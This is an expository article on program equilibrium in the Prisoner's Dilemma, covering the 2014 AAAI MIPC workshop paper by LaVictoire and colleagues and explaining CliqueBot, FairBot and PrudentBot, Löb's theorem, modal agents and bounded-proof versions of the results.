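# Program Equilibrium at the AAAI-14 Workshop on Multiagent Interaction without Prior Coordination

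## What was the workshop, and what problem did the paper bring to it?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory for games between computer programs that can read each other's source code. Each player submits a program, which chooses a move after reading the opponent's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that two programs can cooperate in this game, even in a single round, if they are copies of each other. In July 2014, a one-day workshop in Québec City included a paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, which described programs that cooperate with programs unlike themselves. They do this by proving theorems about what the other program will do, and no opponent can exploit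 them.

### The workshop

The workshop on Multiagent Interaction without Prior Coordination (MIPC) took place on Monday 28 July 2014, alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It was one of fifteen workshops at the conference, according to Albrecht, Barreto and colleagues (2015) in *Reports of the AAAI 2014 Conference Workshops*, whose abstract misprints the year as 2012. Others dealt with computer poker, health analytics and automated film editing. The organisers' page from AAAI (2014) lists four chairs: Stefano Albrecht of the University of Edinburgh, Samuel Barrett of the University of Texas at Austin, Jacob Crandall of the Masdar Institute and Somchaya Liemhetcharat of A\*STAR in Singapore. They received ten papers and accepted eight, and each paper got two double-blind reviews. With so few reviews and rejections, acceptance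 is weak evidence that a referee checked the proofs line by line. The advisory committee, Subramanian Ramamoorthy, Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso, gave the invited talks.

The chairs explained the workshop's title in AAAI's *Preface* (2014) to the proceedings. They wrote that most established methods for making agents work together depend on some prior agreement, often built into the definition of the problem, where it is easy to miss. A learning algorithm may assume that all the other agents learn in the same way or start from the same beliefs. Distributed optimisation, in which several agents each solve part of a common problem, may assume that costs and rewards divide among them in a particular pattern. Systems that negotiate or argue in a symbolic language tend to assume shared norms and protocols. Such assumptions easily fail in realistic problems, and the chairs wanted methods that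 could do without them. MIPC was a workshop on multiagent systems, not AI safety, and game theory was among the fields the chairs hoped to draw in.

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Robot Soccer* (Barrett and Stone, 2014) is the kind of paper most people would expect from the workshop's title. Barrett and Stone placed a single agent in a simulated team whose other members came from outside their laboratory. These teammates were players from six of the top eight teams in the 2013 competition, plus one publicly released code base. The agent had learned a separate policy for each of the seven types. To identify its teammates' type during a match, it compared their actions with past experience and updated its guess by Bayes' rule. This clearly beat a method that tried out policies and kept the ones that scored, which had only 25 episodes to test all seven. The benefit was smaller with four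 attackers against five defenders than with two against two, because the agent was only one of nine players in the larger game.

Barrett and Stone's agents share a goal but start without knowledge of each other. In the paper by LaVictoire and colleagues, two programs with conflicting interests meet only once, but each has the other's complete source code.

### Games between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the game these payoffs, with Row's first in each cell:

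| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does one point better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Column. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

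There is an old argument for cooperating all the same, which Anatol Rapoport put forward in the 1960s. Two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. Whatever Row decides, Column will decide too, so the only live outcomes are 2 each and 1 each. Howard called this "clearly an unusual argument" and did not want to wade into the questions about free will and backwards causation that it raises. Howard's way round them was to replace the people with programs and let each program read the other's text. The idea came from the economist Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers, in effect their source code written as a number, on their foreheads. (Binmore, as LaVictoire and colleagues point out, still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.)

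The general form and the name come from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In a program game, each player submits a program in an agreed language. Each program can read both its own text and the other program's, and it must stop and produce a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could get more by changing only their own program. It is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game in which the strategies are programs. Tennenholtz traced the idea to John von Neumann's early work on computer design, in which a program is both a set of instructions to carry out and a file that another program can open and compare.

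Mutual defection remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other's source code. No program can earn more than 1 against DefectBot, the program that always defects, so two DefectBots form a program equilibrium. The larger game also has equilibria that the original lacked.

The simplest of the new equilibria uses a program that compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard independently devised it and learned of McAfee's work only when the 1988 article was about to go to print. Tennenholtz reproduced the result for multiagent systems. LaVictoire and colleagues named the program CliqueBot.

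A program that checks for its own text seems to need to contain a full copy of itself, which would need to contain another copy, and so on. Logicians avoid this regress with a standard technique called quining. Howard's version, written first in plain English, consists of a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The algorithm recognises a twin by checking that the other text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. Howard's appendix does the same in 37 lines of BASIC. Tennenholtz doesn't need quining because every program can open both players' files.

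If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player switches to another program, the texts no longer match, and the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects or 0 if it cooperates, so neither player has a reason to switch. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only with copies of itself. Howard calculated how it would do in a population of five CliqueBots and five DefectBots, with each program playing every other once. A DefectBot gets 1 point from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the four other CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five DefectBots, for a total of 13.

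Tennenholtz also showed that comparing texts can make many outcomes equilibria. Suppose the shared program contains an agreed strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies the others can use to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. If all the texts match, each program plays its agreed strategy. If one differs, the others punish its owner. Any outcome that the players can reach by independent strategies is then an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so other outcomes besides mutual cooperation qualify. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates three times in four, Row averages 1.5 and Column 2.25, and neither gains by deviating. Players who rely on matching texts therefore have to agree in advance on both the outcome and the text that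 produces it.

### Why identical code is prior coordination

Howard saw the weakness at once. If someone copies the BASIC program, adds a few spaces to one line, and alters the stored copy to match, the new program recognises only exact copies of itself. It works just as the original does, yet the two defect against each other because each compares characters and finds a difference. LaVictoire and colleagues observe that Howard's and McAfee's own programs would also defect against each other, since Howard wrote in BASIC and McAfee in the language of recursion theory. Two players who want to cooperate and have the same idea can therefore still get 1 each.

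To get 2, they must have agreed beforehand on a text, character for character. This is exactly the kind of prior coordination the workshop's chairs had in mind, and the problem's set-up assumes it without saying so. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote that a world of CliqueBots would resemble "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

One possible repair is for a program to carry a list of acceptable opponents and cooperate with any program on it. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else, and also described a pair of programs that recognise each other but not themselves. These repairs let a program cooperate with more opponents, but they still require agreement, because someone must have foreseen the other program, or the relevant part of it.

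A more natural plan is to run the opponent's code to see what it does, regardless of how it is written. Program A runs program B with A's own text as input and waits for B's move. This works against a simple opponent. But if B follows the same plan, it starts by running A on B's text, that inner copy of A starts by running B, and so on without end. None of these runs ever returns an answer, so neither program ever moves.

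Howard also described this regress, and concluded that a tournament would need a time limit. A limit guarantees that the programs stop, but not that they cooperate. Suppose each program simulates the other for a fixed number of steps and defects if it has no answer by then. Two copies with the same limit will both run out of steps and defect. Simulation does succeed when only one program simulates the other. A program on a fast computer can run a slower opponent to the end and copy its move, so the slow program does best to cooperate, which earns it 2 instead of 1. But for every such program, there is another that can run for longer and predict its move in turn.

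LaVictoire and colleagues designed programs that try to prove things about their opponents instead of running them. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot adds a second test so that it defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

### Where the result came from

The work began in decision theory. *Robust Cooperation*, a history by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that draws on conversations with many of the contributors, starts in December 2011 with Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich. Working with Vladimir Nesov, Slepnev posted a formal model of one of the newer theories of rational choice that philosophers and programmers were then discussing online. MIRI, a Berkeley organisation founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, presents the episode as a case study in "Friendly AI" research, its name at the time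 for work on making advanced AI safe. Slepnev also wrote the central proof, that FairBot cooperates with itself, in an unpublished 2012 draft. LaVictoire and colleagues reproduce the proof with permission.

Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, had meanwhile tried to formalise a theory of Yudkowsky's. In August 2012 Slepnev found a fatal flaw in the attempt. LaVictoire repaired it the next month by letting the program, now named Masquerade, move up through a series of formal systems. In October, however, LaVictoire noticed that Masquerade failed LaVictoire's own test of optimality. The problem was still unsolved when MIRI held a research workshop in April 2013. LaVictoire opened with a tutorial on Masquerade, and the participants' changes to it led to a broader class of programs that act on proofs. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both at Google, developed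 software to compute how such programs play against each other. The software is a better safeguard against errors in the particular match-ups than two workshop reviews. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, came up with PrudentBot.

In September 2013 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one claim in the draft, about sufficiently complicated opponents with which these programs fail to cooperate, was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. The finished paper states the claim but only sketches the argument. In December Benja Fallenstein noticed a gap elsewhere in the draft and supplied patches. LaVictoire uploaded the paper to the preprint server arXiv in January 2014 as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), with the six authors in alphabetical order.

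The workshop paper is "essentially a shortened version" of the longer one, according to MIRI's May 2014 announcement, *New Paper*. It lists the authors in a different order, with LaVictoire of the software company Quixey first, followed by Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI, Barasz of the Swiss firm Nilcons, Christiano of the University of California at Berkeley, and Herreshoff of Google. They also adapted the argument for the workshop's audience. The long version calls cooperation between CliqueBots "inherently brittle", while the objection in the short one is that it "inherently requires prior coordination beyond the swap of source code".

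The short version keeps FairBot, PrudentBot and the proofs about them. It omits the general theory of the class they belong to, along with the theorem that explains why PrudentBot has to examine how its opponent treats a third program. It also omits the list of open problems and the section on why a best program is so hard to define.

### The rest of the series

MIPC ran for four consecutive years, in Québec City, Austin, Phoenix and São Paulo. The last meeting, in May 2017, was part of a different conference, AAMAS. Judging by the titles, no later contribution was about program equilibrium. The programme of MIPC 2015 has seven contributed talks, on subjects such as flocking, coalitions of robots and learning other agents' policies. The computer science bibliography dblp, in *AAAI Workshop* (2016), lists five papers for Phoenix. Two of them use game theory, one for coalitions of humans and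 robots and one for agents with limited models of each other, but neither title mentions programs that read source code. The five contributed talks at MIPC 2017 also appear to be on other subjects. The 2017 programme included a 45-minute discussion of the future of the series.

The organisers also edited a special issue of the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. Albrecht, Liemhetcharat and Stone report in *Multiagent Interaction without Prior Coordination* that they sent each of nine manuscripts to three reviewers and accepted five. Those articles cover opponents that switch strategies, three years of a robot soccer competition for mixed teams, planning by self-interested teammates, learned models of other agents, and the choice of which agents to train for a team. Soccer with unfamiliar teammates was also on the workshop's programme in 2015 and 2017.

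## How do two programs cooperate by proving things about each other?

When two FairBots meet, each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. Because each one's move depends on the other's, it is not obvious how either could reach a decision. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

FairBot looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for whole numbers. PA has axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. All its statements are about numbers, but logicians can encode the text of a program or a proof as a number. PA can therefore express "program X cooperates when it reads program Y" as a statement about numbers, and may be able to prove it. PA can also express "there is a proof of P in PA", which logicians write as □P and pronounce "box P".

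Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, distinguishes □P from the similar claim "PA proves P". That claim is made about PA from the outside, while □P is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a PA proof. PA can therefore prove facts about what a program will do if a certain proof exists.

Löb's theorem concerns the sentence □P → P, "if P is provable, then P":

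> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Mathematicians who trust PA believe that whatever it proves is true, so they accept □P → P for every P. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P. If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the statement that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

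The theorem also has a constructive use, because □P → P describes a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a proof of P would be enough to make P true. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) recalls a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the patient's belief in it. Smullyan argued that, by Löb's theorem, the cure is bound to work.

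The standard proof, which Critch and colleagues summarise in words, has four steps. Assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". Logic allows this kind of self-reference, much as quining allows a program to contain its own text.
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then PA can also prove that Ψ is provable, by checking the proof. Putting this together with what Ψ states, PA can prove P. So □Ψ implies □P.
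3. By assumption □P implies P, so □Ψ implies P. But that is just what Ψ states, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since there is a proof of Ψ, PA can prove □Ψ. By step 3, it follows that P.

No step needs an infinite chain of proofs about proofs, because Ψ refers to itself.

### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot", and otherwise defects. The rule mentions FairBot, so the program needs access to its own text. It gets this by quining, as CliqueBot does, but uses the text only to state what it is trying to prove. In the idealised version that LaVictoire and colleagues study, FairBot can always determine whether a proof exists, however long. A real program would have to limit the length of the proofs it considers. In announcing the longer paper on the forum LessWrong, LaVictoire traced the idea to a 2010 post there, which already included such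 a limit.

Most people expect two FairBots to defect. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes the natural worry that neither is instructed to take a "leap of faith" and move first. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do if their proofs had a length limit. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof within the limit and would defect.

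Let P be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves P, then FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so P is true. This implication follows from FairBot's code, so PA proves □P → P, where □P means "PA proves P". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the two copies of FairBot cooperate.

This version relies on the two programs being identical, which might suggest that FairBot is only a more elaborate CliqueBot. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give a longer proof for two differently written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves each of these lines:

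1. **(□A → B) and (□B → A).** FairBot₂ cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot₁ does, and vice versa. PA can read both facts off the two programs.
2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** If both proofs exist, both programs cooperate. This follows from line 1 by ordinary logic.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can add one step to get a proof of A, or one step to get a proof of B.
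4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This joins lines 3 and 2.
5. **A and B.** Line 4 has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P, so Löb's theorem applies.

PA therefore proves both A and B. FairBot₁ finds the proof of B, FairBot₂ finds the proof of A, and both cooperate. This argument works without comparing the two programs' texts. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the corresponding result for two identical FairBots with a length limit.

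### Why they don't prove defection instead

Mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. If both FairBots defect, neither has a proof that the other cooperates, so each is right to defect. Barasz and colleagues say in a footnote that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry. FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, and defects otherwise.

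To prove defection in the same way, PA would have to prove "if there is a proof that both defect, then both defect", which it can't. If there were a proof that FairBot₂ defects, FairBot₁ would defect too, unless there were also a proof that FairBot₂ cooperates. Both proofs could exist only if PA were inconsistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. As LaVictoire put it, "the formal system can't know it won't find a contradiction".

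Critch and colleagues reverse FairBot's rule with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot and never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Each copy defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, so Löb's theorem makes defection the self-fulfilling outcome.

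### Safety and equilibrium

FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that what it proves is true, then the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so FairBot is unexploitable. As Levine notes, the argument needs only a small part of PA's soundness, namely that PA proves no falsehoods about what these programs output.

Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium in which each player gets 2. Suppose Row switches to another program while Column keeps FairBot. If FairBot still cooperates, Row's new program must be cooperating too, so Row gets 2 and not the 3 it would get by exploiting FairBot. If FairBot defects, Row gets at most 1.

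Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. The first player to switch to FairBot neither gains nor loses, because FairBot also gets 1 against DefectBot.

### Which differences do no harm

Because the five-line proof depends only on what the programs do, FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and encode programs as numbers in different ways. A FairBot in BASIC cooperates with one in the language of recursion theory, whereas Howard's and McAfee's CliqueBots could not cooperate across languages.

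The two programs can even use different formal systems. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, it is enough that the systems share a core to which Löb's theorem applies, and that this core can prove that both systems include it. In their example, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, while the other uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both contain PA, and the proof of cooperation uses only PA.

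This difference harms safety more than cooperation. The axiom that PA is inconsistent is false if PA is sound, so a FairBot that relies on it can prove false things about its opponents. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates if PA proves a contradiction and defects otherwise. The opponent always defects, but this FairBot can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

### PrudentBot

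FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, since it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. It gets 2 from the match, although it could defect and get 3. PrudentBot corrects this with an additional test. It cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The test against DefectBot separates opponents that cooperate conditionally from those that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues consider programs that look only at what PA can prove about how the opponent treats them. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with it. The program can't tell the two apart, so it has to cooperate with both. To treat them differently, it must look at how they treat some third program.

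**Against DefectBot**, PrudentBot defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA is consistent there is no proof that it cooperates.

**Against CooperateBot**, PrudentBot defects and gets 3. There is a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, but PrudentBot also needs a proof in PA+1 that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 doesn't prove false statements.

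**Against FairBot**, PrudentBot cooperates. FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Anyone can check that proof mechanically, so PA proves that it exists. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to "cooperate if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with me". This is the same as FairBot's rule, so the five-line argument applies again and both programs cooperate.

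When PrudentBot plays against itself, it also passes the DefectBot test, since PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. The only remaining condition is again FairBot's rule, so the two copies cooperate.

The DefectBot test needs PA+1 because PA cannot prove the defections it checks for. FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that one, so FairBot defects against DefectBot exactly if PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects. PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. The same is true of PrudentBot's defection against DefectBot. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

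This makes PrudentBot pickier than FairBot about which formal systems its partners use. Consider a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. It defects against DefectBot only if PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot prove, so PrudentBot defects against it. An ordinary FairBot would cooperate with it. LaVictoire and colleagues suggest running the DefectBot test in a much stronger system, PA+n, where each step up adds the axiom that the previous system is consistent. PrudentBot could then cooperate with more programs without becoming exploitable, because its protection against exploitation comes from the other test, which checks that the partner cooperates with PrudentBot.

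The table gives the payoffs for all pairs of the five programs, with the row program's payoff first. The last column is the row program's total payoff from playing each of the five once, including a copy of itself.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 7 |
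| **CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 8 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 9 |

FairBot only ties with CliqueBot here because it scores one point more than CliqueBot against PrudentBot and one point less against CooperateBot. The totals depend on the mix of opponents, and DefectBot would rank higher if there were more CooperateBots.

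### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

LaVictoire and colleagues anticipate the objection that FairBot is right to cooperate with CooperateBot, because doing so rewards a partner that trusts it blindly. They reply that this view comes from thinking of CooperateBot as a person.

Their counterexample is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could "defect" by mutating and making the person ill enough to need a hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. With suitable payoffs, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. Cooperating with it would mean going out and infecting one's friends, but nobody feels obliged to do that in return for the virus not mutating. LaVictoire makes the same point about rocks that happen not to fall on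 someone. Anything in nature that does not predict a player's actions behaves like a CooperateBot or a DefectBot, and a program that cooperates with all the CooperateBots will waste a great deal.

They allow two exceptions. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly might be worth negotiating with, but it would not be a CooperateBot. And someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different payoffs. With the numbers used here, when Row defects against CooperateBot, Row gains 1 point and CooperateBot loses 2. If Row values CooperateBot's points more than half as much as its own, it prefers to cooperate, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

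This is a good answer to the objection that CooperateBot gets hurt, because the payoffs should already include that concern. It is less convincing against the view that a trusting partner *deserves* cooperation. The virus example doesn't test that view because nobody thinks a virus deserves anything, whereas a person might submit CooperateBot out of goodwill.

There is also a strategic reason to cooperate with CooperateBot. *My solution, which assumes computation is expensive*, a comment on an online forum, proposes defecting against any program that defects against CooperateBot. Programs that follow this policy can recognise one another with little computation. They also lose little by cooperating with CooperateBots, because CooperateBots do badly and are likely to be rare. Suppose some players submit "enforcers", FairBots that also require proof that their opponent cooperates with CooperateBot.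 PrudentBot gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each enforcer, while FairBot gets 2 from both. PrudentBot then does better than FairBot only if CooperateBots outnumber enforcers.

So whether exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile depends on which other programs are playing. But enforcers could protect any other program in the same way, even DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues point out that a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code, and they doubt that programs with such arbitrary rules would arise naturally. An enforcer that protects CooperateBot is perhaps less arbitrary than most, since people punish those who exploit trusting people.

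Cooperating with CooperateBots may also help DefectBot, which gets 3 from CooperateBot and only 1 from every other program in the table. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, making it harder for DefectBots to survive. FairBots do not put this pressure on CooperateBots. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, and in most of them FairBots with a length limit on proofs coexisted with CooperateBots. DefectBot could invade a population made up only of CooperateBots. PrudentBot was not among the eight programs, so the simulations do not test Critch and colleagues' suggestion.

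## Which programs does the logic cover, and does the result survive limited computing?

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class of programs that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A simple calculation gives the outcome of any match between two modal agents. No real computer could run these programs, because they can always determine whether a proof of any length exists. Later researchers limited the length of proofs. FairBot still cooperates with its copies under such a limit, but nobody yet knows whether PrudentBot does.

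### Modal agents

A modal agent chooses its move using only what is provable about its opponent's moves, either against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. A formula expresses its rule. Against an opponent X, FairBot cooperates if this is true:

> □(X cooperates with FairBot)

PrudentBot cooperates if this is true:

> □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot)

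The second half restates the PA+1 test, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from PA's consistency.

Every mention of the opponent's move must be inside a box. Without this requirement, a match might have several consistent outcomes or none. If two programs copy each other's moves, both could cooperate or both could defect. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves fits both rules. Barasz and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, which let strategies depend directly on each other's output.

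Each modal agent has a rank. Agents of rank 0, such as CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, don't refer to any third program. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot. An agent can refer only to third programs of lower rank than its own, so the chain of references always ends.

Barasz and colleagues proved that the formulas of two modal agents uniquely determine their moves against each other, so other differences in the agents' source code don't affect those moves.

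### Calculating a match level by level

The calculation uses levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P is true at a level if P is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so □P is true at level 0 for every P, even "0 = 1". Level 0 is therefore like a world in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. From level 1 upwards, □(0 = 1) is false, so PA counts as consistent.

Since the moves depend only on statements in boxes, the moves at lower levels determine those at each higher level. They can therefore be computed from the bottom up. After some level each move stops changing, and that final value is the program's actual move.

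When FairBot plays against FairBot, each copy cooperates at a level if the other cooperates at all lower levels. There are no levels below 0, so both cooperate at level 0. They cooperate at level 1 because both did at level 0, and the same reasoning applies at every later level.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable. It would cooperate at level 1 only if DefectBot had cooperated at level 0. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot defects from level 1 on.

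Against CooperateBot, the first half of PrudentBot's formula is true at every level. The second half has a box around "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". CooperateBot never defects, so this conditional is true only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent. The box is therefore true at levels 0 and 1 and false from level 2 on, where PrudentBot defects.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
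|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

PA proves the moves that hold at every level, and PA+n proves those that hold from level n on. FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1, so PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its DefectBot test. Proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

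The software by Barasz and Herreshoff automates such calculations. According to Critch and colleagues, it is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents, even though the agents themselves could never run.

### What modal agents cannot do

CliqueBot is not a modal agent. A modal agent has to treat two programs alike if they provably make the same move against every opponent. Suppose someone writes a second version of CliqueBot with different source code that still cooperates only with the original's exact source code. The two versions make the same move against every opponent, but CliqueBot cooperates with the original and defects against the second version.

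Unlike PrudentBot, an agent of rank 0 also cannot achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Its formula's only input is the opponent's move against it, which would be cooperation at every level in both matches.

### Why no agent is best

Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which PrudentBot, or any other modal agent, might be the best. They described several programs that are obstacles to finding one.

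TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1 because they defect against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents play differently against some modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The first gets at least 2 against that agent and the second gets at most 1, so no modal agent can do at least as well as all the others against every opponent.

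JustBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs make the same moves against everyone, and no modal agent can exploit either of them. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, but the program defects against JustBot. Even an agent that was best against all modal opponents could therefore do badly in a game where players may submit any program.

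WaitFairBot comes in versions numbered by K. Like DefectBot, it defects against everyone up to level K. After that, it cooperates only if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. An agent such as PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from some level on, so if K is large enough, it will already be defecting against WaitFairBot at level K. WaitFairBot then never cooperates with it, and both get 1, whereas CooperateBot would get 2 against WaitFairBot. Easwaran had found this claim harder to prove than expected. It shows that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with some sufficiently slow partners.

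These examples don't rule out every standard of optimality, but a usable one would have to allow for opponents that reward or punish an agent for how it treats others.

### A limit on proof length

An unlimited search for a proof never ends if no proof exists. A bounded agent considers only proofs of up to k symbols. Barasz and colleagues wrote, but did not prove, that all their theorems would hold for such agents "with the right parameters", because logicians already knew bounded versions of Löb's theorem.

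One difficulty is in the second step of the proof of Löb's theorem, where PA checks a proof of Ψ and thereby proves that Ψ is provable. The new proof is longer than the one it checks and might exceed the limit. Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of these lengths, which was later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch 2019).

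Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, the bounded theorem is:

> If the system proves that □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all sufficiently large k, then it proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The version that Critch and colleagues use assumes four things about the formal system. The system can describe any computation, write the number k in about log k symbols, and introduce abbreviations in its proofs. It can also check any proof with another proof that is at most a fixed number of times longer.

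A single general proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular limit only requires writing in the number, so a short notation for numbers keeps the proof short. A limit of a million, for example, takes seven digits. As k grows, the limit soon exceeds the length of the proof.

Let P(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If P(k) has a proof within the limit, FairBot finds it and cooperates. This satisfies the theorem's condition, so the two copies cooperate once k is large enough. FairBot remains unexploitable at any limit.

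Critch also proved that bounded FairBots cooperate with many programs besides copies of themselves. Roughly, they cooperate with any opponent that always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. They defect against an opponent whose code is too complex to analyse within their computing limit, even if it would have cooperated.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". CUPOD is the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues call the two programs DupocBot and CupodBot.

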